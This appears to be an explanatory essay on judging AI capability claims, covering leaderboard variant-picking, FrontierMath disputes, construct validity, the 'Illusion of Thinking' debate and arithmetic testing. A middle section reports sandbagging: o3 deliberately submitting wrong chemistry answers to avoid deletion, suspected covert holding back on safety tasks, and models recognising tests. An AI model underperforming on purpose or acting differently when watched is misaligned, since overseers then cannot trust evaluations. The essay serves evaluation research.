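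LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that training on Arena data wins more votes from people. Singh and colleagues had noted that ArenaHard and Arena results have a correlation of 98.6 per cent. But that correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

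### OpenAI's score for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics from the research institute Epoch AI. Most rival models had scored around 2 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

A month later, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this. The Decoder reported that Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI staff denied having used it to develop o3.

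In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed the model more computing power, or run it on different problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes figures of 180 problems for an earlier version of the benchmark and 290 for the one Epoch used. If the 290 include the earlier 180, the choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the 180, or 45 problems, and none of the other 110 would still have scored 15.5 per cent.

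The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model and every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use.

OpenAI therefore tested a model and settings that customers could not buy, while Epoch tested the product. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32 per cent in OpenAI's test and 11 per cent in Epoch's.

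The gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model needs little computing power to repeat a memorised solution, so if extra computing power explains much of the gap, the model was probably working the problems out. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gap it explains, because the company also changed the model.

Companies also choose what to compare their models with. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI had let GPT-4o write out its reasoning but compared it with models that had answered directly. GPT-4o scored 87.2 per cent under the same conditions as the others. OpenAI mentioned the method in a caption, but not that the other models had been at a disadvantage.

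### Picking the best of many variants

A provider can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. On the Arena, models get scores based on whom they beat. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 17 points means that A should win about 52 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent.

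Luck affects every score, because the number of votes is limited. If a provider enters N equally good versions and keeps the highest score, that score will be too high on average:

E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂_N)] > E[R̂ₖ],

where R̂ₖ is the measured score of version k. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the Arena shortly before it launched Llama 4, and that Google had 10 in early 2025. If 27 identical models each had a typical error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

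To test this in practice, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider that can discard the lower score can still gain four places from that noise.

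The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage can be. Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere they give a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that their choice of how much the versions differed was arbitrary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this would disappear as new votes came in.

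A gain of 11 points is about what luck alone could produce. For ten versions to yield a gain of 100 points, their true scores would have to vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 65 points. In that case, the provider would have found a version that voters actually prefer, which LMArena considers a good use of the Arena.

Chatbot Arena voters may prefer a model for reasons that have little to do with its abilities, such as bulleted lists or answers of a particular length (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the Arena, and that the ordinary version did much worse there.

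LMArena said that its policy, published since March 2024, lets any provider enter as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it lists scores only for models that go public. Willison objected that this does not address providers discarding their lower scores. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a provider had tested and how each had scored. Singh and colleagues also called for every score to be published. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, as they acknowledge in the paper.

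LMArena instead promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes will correct for a lucky score, but not for tuning the model to voters' tastes.

### From a score to an ability

Even a score obtained honestly on unseen questions needs interpretation. Psychologists call a trait they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, a *construct*, and say that a test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. The claim that a model multiplies six-digit numbers correctly needs little theory, because a tester can check the products, but the claim that it is good at mathematical reasoning needs more.

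In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. The causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, requires that the trait being tested exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this account hard to defend for language models because researchers who study their internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.

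Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as an argument in which the tester states what she wants to conclude from a score, or use it for, and then defends the assumptions this depends on. Freiesleben objects that this approach doesn't tell her what a term like "reasoning" means. He prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, which defines a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relationships with tasks and other constructs.

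He proposes that researchers draw up such a network before they write a benchmark. For reasoning, they could start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It links reasoning to tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers, drawing logical conclusions and planning, and predicts that people who reason well will also tend to have good working memory. Researchers would write a test for each task and check whether models' scores correlate as the theory predicts. If models that were good at sequences were no better than others at logic, it would be hard to justify calling a sequence test a measure of reasoning.

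Freiesleben accepts that abilities may be related differently in language models than in people. Scores may also correlate because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers applied psychologists' usual statistical methods to models' benchmark results, the main "ability" they identified was largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's own statistical model, which treats size and ability separately, predicted results on new benchmarks better than a method based on size trends. However, it uses each model's parameter count, which providers of closed models often keep secret.

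The argument-based account is easier to apply to a single score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which Freiesleben co-wrote, sets out a procedure in which the tester states her conclusion, lists the conditions under which the score would support it, looks for evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to fit what she finds.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief for policymakers, offers a shorter version in three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? These questions apply, for example, to the 93.18 per cent that Vals AI reported for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond.

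- **What is the claim?** Suppose someone cites the score as proof that Fable 5 can reason like a graduate student.
- **What did Vals AI test?** It gave the product multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the fallback model answered more than a third of them.
- **Do they match?** No. The score supports the claim that Fable 5 and its fallback together can answer such questions in these three sciences, provided that the models had not seen them in training.

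Even if Fable 5 had answered every question itself, the score would not have been enough to support a broader claim about its abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues say that a claim about specialised science in general would need questions from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and questions without multiple-choice answers. A claim about general reasoning would also need results on tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles, and a comparison with other established tests of reasoning.

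### Keeping the questions secret

Testers increasingly keep their questions private so that developers cannot train on them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material in its Intelligence Index to 40 per cent "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models' scores were too high for the test to be useful. Going by the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, private tests make up 60 per cent of version 5, released in October.

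Outsiders cannot repeat a private test, judge whether its questions suit the claim, or check its answer key for mistakes. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of one of its tests. With a private test, readers have to trust the company to find such errors.

New questions avoid contamination for a while, but good ones take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and ended up with 1,205. A program can easily put new numbers into old problems, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. That matters less for plain multiplication, where problems differ only in their numbers. For harder skills, Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

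An independent tester can prevent a company from reporting only its best attempts. But the tester may depend on that company for money, as happened with FrontierMath.

Outsiders who test a closed model also have to send their questions to its provider. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to closed models through APIs because they believed providers typically do not train on such queries. They held back some extra problems in case they were wrong.

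Epoch's plan to withhold the solutions to 50 problems gives only partial protection, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them. A tester can also send a random 100 of her 1,000 questions and save the rest, but this makes the margin of error about three times as wide.

The ARC Prize Foundation faced this choice with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests of abstract reasoning because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over those questions.

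A provider could keep questions for 30 days without training on them, or promise to delete them at once and still copy them. The foundation had to trust the provider either way, but the retention rule allowed more time for misuse or a leak. By refusing to run the test, the foundation protected the questions for testing later models, but left the public without a verified ARC score for the model that then ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index.

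## Does a failure show that the ability is missing?

A test can also make a model look less capable than it is. If a closed model gets 483,917 × 620,458 wrong, it may be unable to multiply six-digit numbers, or it may have failed for another reason. Linguists and psychologists have long faced this problem, because people and animals also fail tests of things they can do.

### Competence and performance

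In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, her knowledge of the language, from her *performance*, what she says and understands on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence may know the grammar but have run out of memory.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should accept that a machine may fail a task despite having the underlying ability, as they already do for infants and apes. Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them some objects resting on a surface and others floating in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, which showed that they knew unsupported objects fall.

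A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, perhaps only because it has the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than the silence of a chimpanzee that nobody has taught to sign.

On a related philosophical account of ability, a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Some philosophers have adapted this to language models, saying that a model can do a task if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it attempts the task. They can define an attempt by how the output changes with the prompt, so they don't need to assume that the model has intentions. In a multiplication problem, for example, the answer should change if the tester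 changes 483,917 to 483,918, but not if she writes "times" instead of "×".

By this standard, a refusal is not an attempt, so the medical questions that Claude Fable 5 refused provide no evidence about its medical knowledge. Failure with one prompt doesn't show that the ability is missing either, because another prompt may work. The standard therefore makes it hard to establish that a model lacks an ability, since the tester has to argue that no reasonable prompt would have helped. It also leaves the tester with little evidence about a model that attempts only a few of the problems.

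### Judging models too harshly or too kindly

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticise researchers who question a model's successes but readily accept its failures as evidence that it lacks an ability. They also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is dismissing an ability because the model's method is not a human one. In their view, a model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a model that has only memorised a table of sums can't, because it would fail on new numbers.

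Some people also hold models to a higher standard than themselves. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how testers may expect near-perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring the mistakes people make. Few people could multiply 100 pairs of six-digit numbers on paper without a mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't multiply.

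The opposite mistake is to explain every failure away. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could solve puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool.

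Millière and Rathkopf think trouble keeping track of positions could account for the drop in performance on the scrambled puzzles. But keeping track of positions is arguably part of the puzzle, and people have to do it too. The explanation is useful if it leads to a prediction, such as that a model with a counting tool will solve them. If its defenders would accept no result as evidence against the ability, their claim can't be tested.

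*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper about models that process images as well as text, offers a way to test such explanations. The tester identifies what a task depends on and supplies it herself. She then compares three success rates:

natural capability = P(success);
intrinsic capability = P(success | the tester supplies correct prerequisites);
resilience = P(success | the tester supplies false prerequisites).

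Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of long multiplications right on its own and 98 per cent when the tester gives it the correct partial products. The model can add the partial products, so most of its errors must arise in the earlier steps. If its score had stayed at 40 per cent, the addition would have been the weak point. The tester can also supply false partial products to see how far the model relies on what it is given. The 98 per cent doesn't measure how well the model multiplies, because the tester did much of the calculation.

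### Failures caused by the test

Some failures come from how a tokenizer splits text, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The same can happen with numbers. A tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left turns 234567 into 234 and 567, but 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The thousands digit, 4, comes last in its token in one number and first in the other. A tester can put spaces between the digits and see whether the errors change.

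A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation as many times as the user chooses before it produces a word. The model was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same weights and question, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. With commercial models, the equivalent restriction is a limit on how much working the model can write, or software that cuts off its answer.

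Sometimes a model fails because the test is faulty. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. Failing that test is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the skill.

Testers can also fail at *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or training to get a model to show what it can do. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

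### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Several of these problems arose together in a dispute about *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported tests of such models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

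Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each level of puzzle difficulty, allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond some level the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Close to that level, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

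Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that he said Anthropic's Claude Opus had mostly written. He argued that the test did not separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to type out the answer. In someone else's earlier rerun of the Tower of Hanoi test, a model described the pattern and then wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

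The token limit explains less than Lawsen first thought. An early version of his comment assumed that models listed all the moves again at every step, which would have used up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models list the moves only once. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and models reach the limit only at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepted that most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks.

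Lawsen therefore argued that the models stopped early by choice. That may explain answers that break off, but not wrong moves. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a wrong move before the fiftieth move, though with 10 disks it had made more than 100 correct moves.

Occasional slips are not a full explanation either. If a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95 per cent of the time and is equally likely to slip on every move, its chance of solving nine disks is

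0.95^(511/31) ≈ 43%.

The reported scores fell much faster than that, so the models probably made more errors per move as the puzzles grew.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is stronger. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The test included such cases and scored them as failures, so those scores are worthless as evidence of a model's ability. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

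Lawsen also ran a retest in which he asked several models for a short computer program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. He reported very high accuracy but gave no figures, and said he could not afford enough trials for a strong statistical result. Writing this program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced a solution from their training data.

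His result is compatible with Apple's. A model may know the method and still make mistakes when it carries out hundreds of steps in text, as the experiment with the method in the prompt also suggests. The evidence supports the limited claim that these models, without tools, could not reliably write out long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. It does not show that they were unable to reason about the puzzle. Similarly, a model that makes mistakes when it multiplies 100-digit numbers step by step may be able to write a program that multiplies them correctly.

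### When the model holds back

A model's own conduct may also lower its score. Testers call this *sandbagging* when it is deliberate. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test, along with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out all the right answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. Someone who saw only the submitted answers would have concluded that it was bad at chemistry.

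Sandbagging is also a concern when nobody has planted such a note. The newsletter Transformer quotes the system card of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as saying of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was holding back on safety-related tasks it doesn't like, though this is a suspicion rather than a measured result. Outsiders have even less evidence, because they often cannot see a closed model's reasoning.

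A tester can check whether a model is underperforming by giving it the same problems with different stated purposes. Suppose it solves 700 of 1,000 coding problems when the tester describes them as ordinary software work, but only 500 when she describes them as safety research. The gap is too large to be chance, so the description caused it, whether or not the model held back on purpose. Someone who used only the second description would have underestimated the model's coding ability. Even 700 is a lower limit, because the model may have held back there too.

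A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, the model privately considered that it might be under test. It did so more often in some scenarios, including those about resisting shutdown and those that gave it a lot of autonomy.

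If a model doesn't say that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. O'Brien reports that when the British government's institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations as tests but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for alignment tests. AISI explains that these measure whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result doesn't show how it would behave otherwise. In a capability test, awareness lowers the score only if the model also has some reason to do badly. A test of dangerous skills might give it such a reason, but a multiplication test probably wouldn't, unless the tester attached a note like the one in the chemistry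 experiment.

### When failures are evidence of absence

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines what a model can and cannot do by its probability of success on a task. A task is out of reach if that probability is practically zero, and feasible if it is high enough for the model to solve the task reliably with a limited amount of computing. Many tasks fall in between. For a tester, this means that a run of failures only sets an upper limit on the probability. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit p comes from

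(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n.

After 25 failures, the number of samples in Apple's tests, the model's chance of success could still be as high as 11 per cent. After 300 failures, it could be no higher than about 1 per cent, but if every attempt used the same prompt, the failures show only that this prompt doesn't work.

Repeated failures are good evidence that an ability is missing when they meet several conditions. The problems must be solvable and the marking correct. The model must attempt the problems, with enough room for its working and its answer. It must still fail when the tester tries several prompts, including those most likely to help, and when the tester changes the stated purpose. It should also succeed on easier problems in the same format, because otherwise the format may be causing the failures.

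Suppose a closed model gets 98 per cent of three-digit multiplications right but none of 300 six-digit ones. The tester tries worked examples, spaces between the digits and more room for working, with 300 new problems each time, and still gets no right answers. She can then reasonably conclude that this version cannot multiply six-digit numbers without a calculator. A screenshot of one wrong product is much weaker evidence, because it shows only one attempt at one problem.

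Even a well-supported negative claim should cover only the systems tested. Firestone's example of a real machine failure was judging whether two shapes are the same or different. Kim and colleagues had trained nine *convolutional networks*, a common type of image-recognition system, on such problems, and all nine did little better than chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone could find no superficial explanation for the failure. The networks had only two labels to choose from, as people did, and even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. He concluded that people and these networks really differ, but allowed that the networks might still show the ability on another test.

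Kim and colleagues had gone further and called the failure a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, a broad class that includes convolutional ones. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, then found that certain pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could learn the distinction and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reported that convolutional networks could learn it too, through *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it picks up new ones more easily. The nine original networks had failed as reported, but not because convolutional networks are unable to learn the task.

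## What test results would show that a model can do arithmetic?

Every multiplication problem has one right answer, and a program can generate as many new problems as a tester wants. The tester can therefore rule out other explanations for a run of right answers one by one. The table lists the steps and shows whether an outsider can take each one with a closed model.

| Step | Explanation it can remove | Can an outsider do it with a closed model? |
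|---|---|---|
| State the operation, the lengths, and the working and tools allowed | The model succeeded at an easier task than the one claimed | Yes, but she may not see the working |
| Draw the numbers at random | Luck, or a choice of easy problems | Yes |
| Count the possible problems | Stored answers, if the numbers are long | Yes |
| Search the training data | Stored answers, if the numbers are short | No |
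| Lengthen the numbers | Rules that work only for short numbers | Yes |
| Change the wording, format and order | Rules tied to one way of writing the problem | Yes |
| Sort the mistakes | Partial rules | Yes, if there are enough mistakes |
| Switch off tools | A calculator | She can ask for it but cannot confirm it |

### Stating the claim

OpenAI's GPT-5 multiplied far more accurately when it wrote out more working. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 500 multiplications involving numbers with up to 15 significant digits. At the highest reasoning setting, it used an average of 8,749 tokens per problem and got 97.8 per cent exactly right. At the lowest setting, it used an average of 21 tokens and got 14.2 per cent right. A testable claim has to specify such conditions, for example: "With up to 32,768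 tokens of working and no calculator, this version gives the exact product of two twenty-digit numbers at least 99 per cent of the time."

The claim should also say how many attempts the model gets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open-weight models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. Models that did about equally well on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. For example, a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving any problem on any attempt would solve about 97 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.9³²) at least once in 32 attempts. A model that always solved the same tenth of the problems and never the rest would stay at 10 per cent. The first-attempt score is the relevant one for someone who cannot check the model's answers.

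### Choosing the problems

*LLM Mental Math*, an informal web test, shows why the choice of problems matters. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on it. But the test uses a fixed list of problems, including 12 × 12, 123 × 456 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Patterned problems like these are much more likely than random ones to appear in training data, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how a model would do with other numbers.

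The answer key needs checking too. According to the page, no model had solved the same test's nine-digit problem in May 2025. But the expected answer in that earlier run was wrong because JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit product, so a model that gave the right answer would have failed.

If a tester draws problems at random and the model answers them all correctly, the result gives an upper bound on the model's error rate, just as a run of failures gives an upper bound on its success rate. For example, if the model answers 300 out of 300 correctly, its error rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

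The tester needs a separate sample of problems for each number length. If she drew from all numbers with up to 20 digits, nine in ten would have exactly 20, and only one in 100,000 would have 15 or fewer. Random samples also miss rare, difficult cases. When adding two numbers, for example, a carry can travel through several columns if the digits in each add up to nine, but five such columns in a row occur at a given place in only one random sum in 100,000. The tester can include extra problems of this kind, as long as she reports their scores separately.

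### Could the model have stored the answers?

If the training data contain K of the N possible multiplication problems, a random test of n problems will include nK/N of them on average. Even if the training data contained a billion of the 810 billion problems that multiply two six-digit numbers, a test of 1,000 random ones would include only about one from the training data.

A developer could generate far more than a billion, though. At about 15 tokens each, the products of all pairs of six-digit numbers would take about 12 trillion tokens, a third of the 36 trillion Alibaba reported using to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. That would be a strange use of a training budget, but the count alone doesn't rule it out.

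A model that correctly multiplies randomly chosen pairs of twenty-digit numbers is almost certainly not recalling the answers from its training data. There are 8.1 × 10³⁹ such pairs. A training set of 100 trillion tokens containing only these problems, at 40 tokens each, would hold 2.5 trillion of them. The chance that a random problem was among them would be about 3 in 10²⁸.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could handle only short numbers, and there are few enough sums of short numbers that a model could have memorised many of the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 got 100 per cent of two-digit additions right, 80.2 per cent of three-digit ones, 25.5 per cent of four-digit ones and 9.3 per cent of five-digit ones. It got 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications right. Because there are only 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers,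 the researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17, and only 2 of their 2,000 subtractions. Copying those 17 answers would explain less than one percentage point of the 80.2 per cent score. The search would have missed sums laid out in tables or worded differently, but GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which copying would not explain. Only OpenAI could run this search, because nobody else had the training data.

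A model can depend on its training data even if it has never seen the exact problem. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J and two smaller models whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appeared in the text and found that the models did better on problems with common numbers. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23, though a general procedure should work equally well for both. In some tests, accuracy differed by more than 70 points between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth.

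Outsiders cannot count how often a number appears in a closed model's training data, but they can compare the model's accuracy on familiar numbers, such as recent years and powers of two, with its accuracy on random numbers of the same length. Random twenty-digit numbers largely avoid the problem of familiarity, since hardly any of them have ever appeared in print.

### Making the numbers longer

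*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 solved 59 per cent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers and did much worse on longer ones. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect at the lengths it had trained on but failed on longer ones. The paper concluded that such models match pieces of calculations seen in training and do not learn a general procedure.

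A model that follows a sound procedure can still become less accurate as numbers get longer, so a decline alone does not show that it lacks one. Suppose the model gets each digit of an answer right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. It will get 0.99¹² ≈ 89 per cent of 12-digit answers right, but only 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67 per cent of 40-digit answers. Accuracy may fall faster in long multiplication, because the number of steps grows with the square of the length. Multiplying two six-digit numbers requires 36 products of single digits, and multiplying two twenty-digit numbers requires 400.

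How fast accuracy declines as problems get harder is more informative. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 has a difficulty of 4 × 4 = 16. The paper then fits a curve to each model's results. For GPT-5.4 with typed numerals, the curve gives an accuracy of 99.5 per cent when both factors are three-digit numbers without zeros, 68 per cent for four-digit numbers and 0.6 per cent for five-digit numbers.

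Occasional slips cannot explain such a fall. Three-digit numbers require 9 single-digit products and five-digit numbers require 25. If GPT-5.4 had slipped equally often at every step, its accuracy on five-digit numbers would have been about

0.995^(25/9) ≈ 98.6%.

In this test, GPT-5.4 had no reliable way to multiply five-digit numbers, which may be because it wrote out too few steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes over the same range and started making them only when both numbers had about ten digits. It used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

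### The same problem in another form

A model may also have learned a rule that works only for problems written in a familiar way. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, and to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. Both tasks need the same steps, but GPT-4 did much better on the first, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is far more common on the web. A year later, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 outperformed earlier models on rare tasks but still did better on common ones.

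Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school word problems from GSM8k into templates and wrote 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Scores fell when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average, lowered scores by up to 65 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models copied reasoning steps from their training data.

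Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that many of the drops in score after the numbers in problems were changed were small enough to be chance. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the original ones, which made the arithmetic harder. Their criticism weakens the result for changed numbers but not the large drops after irrelevant remarks were added. Those drops, however, involve reading a problem and deciding what matters in it, and a model could fail at that and still multiply correctly.

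Balter and colleagues tested reading and calculating separately. They presented the same multiplications as typed numerals, typed words, pictures and, for some models, speech. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the load at which the fitted accuracy of their calculations fell to 50 per cent, so higher figures are better.

| Form of the problem | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 |
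|---|---|---|
| Typed numerals | 69 | 70 |
| Typed words | 68 | 65 |
| Picture of numerals | 67 | 62 |
| Picture of words | 61 | 51 |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well in the first three forms, so its limited skill did not depend on typed numerals. Poor results in one form are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama models used many of the same internal components for sums written as symbols, as words and as code, even when they solved a sum in one form and failed it in another.

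Swapping the factors is another simple check, because a × b equals b × a. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of 1,000 problems wrong in each order. If the mistakes are random slips, it will get about 10 problems wrong in both orders and 180 wrong in only one. If it can't multiply certain pairs of numbers, it will get nearly the same 100 problems wrong in both orders. Matching answers aren't necessarily right, since a model that always answered zero would also give the same answer in both orders.

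### Sorting the mistakes

A model's mistakes can show partial rules that its score does not. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open-weight models 16,991 multiplications and allowed them only a short, direct answer. The set included all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so there is no sampling error for those problems, but a range that small is also easy to memorise.

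One of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4 per cent right. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1 per cent on average, so they were usually about the right size. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7 per cent of the time. A wrong digit chosen at random would have the right parity only 44.4 per cent of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. This pattern fits a set of rules that each get part of the answer right. A model that used a complete procedure and made random mistakes would not produce it.

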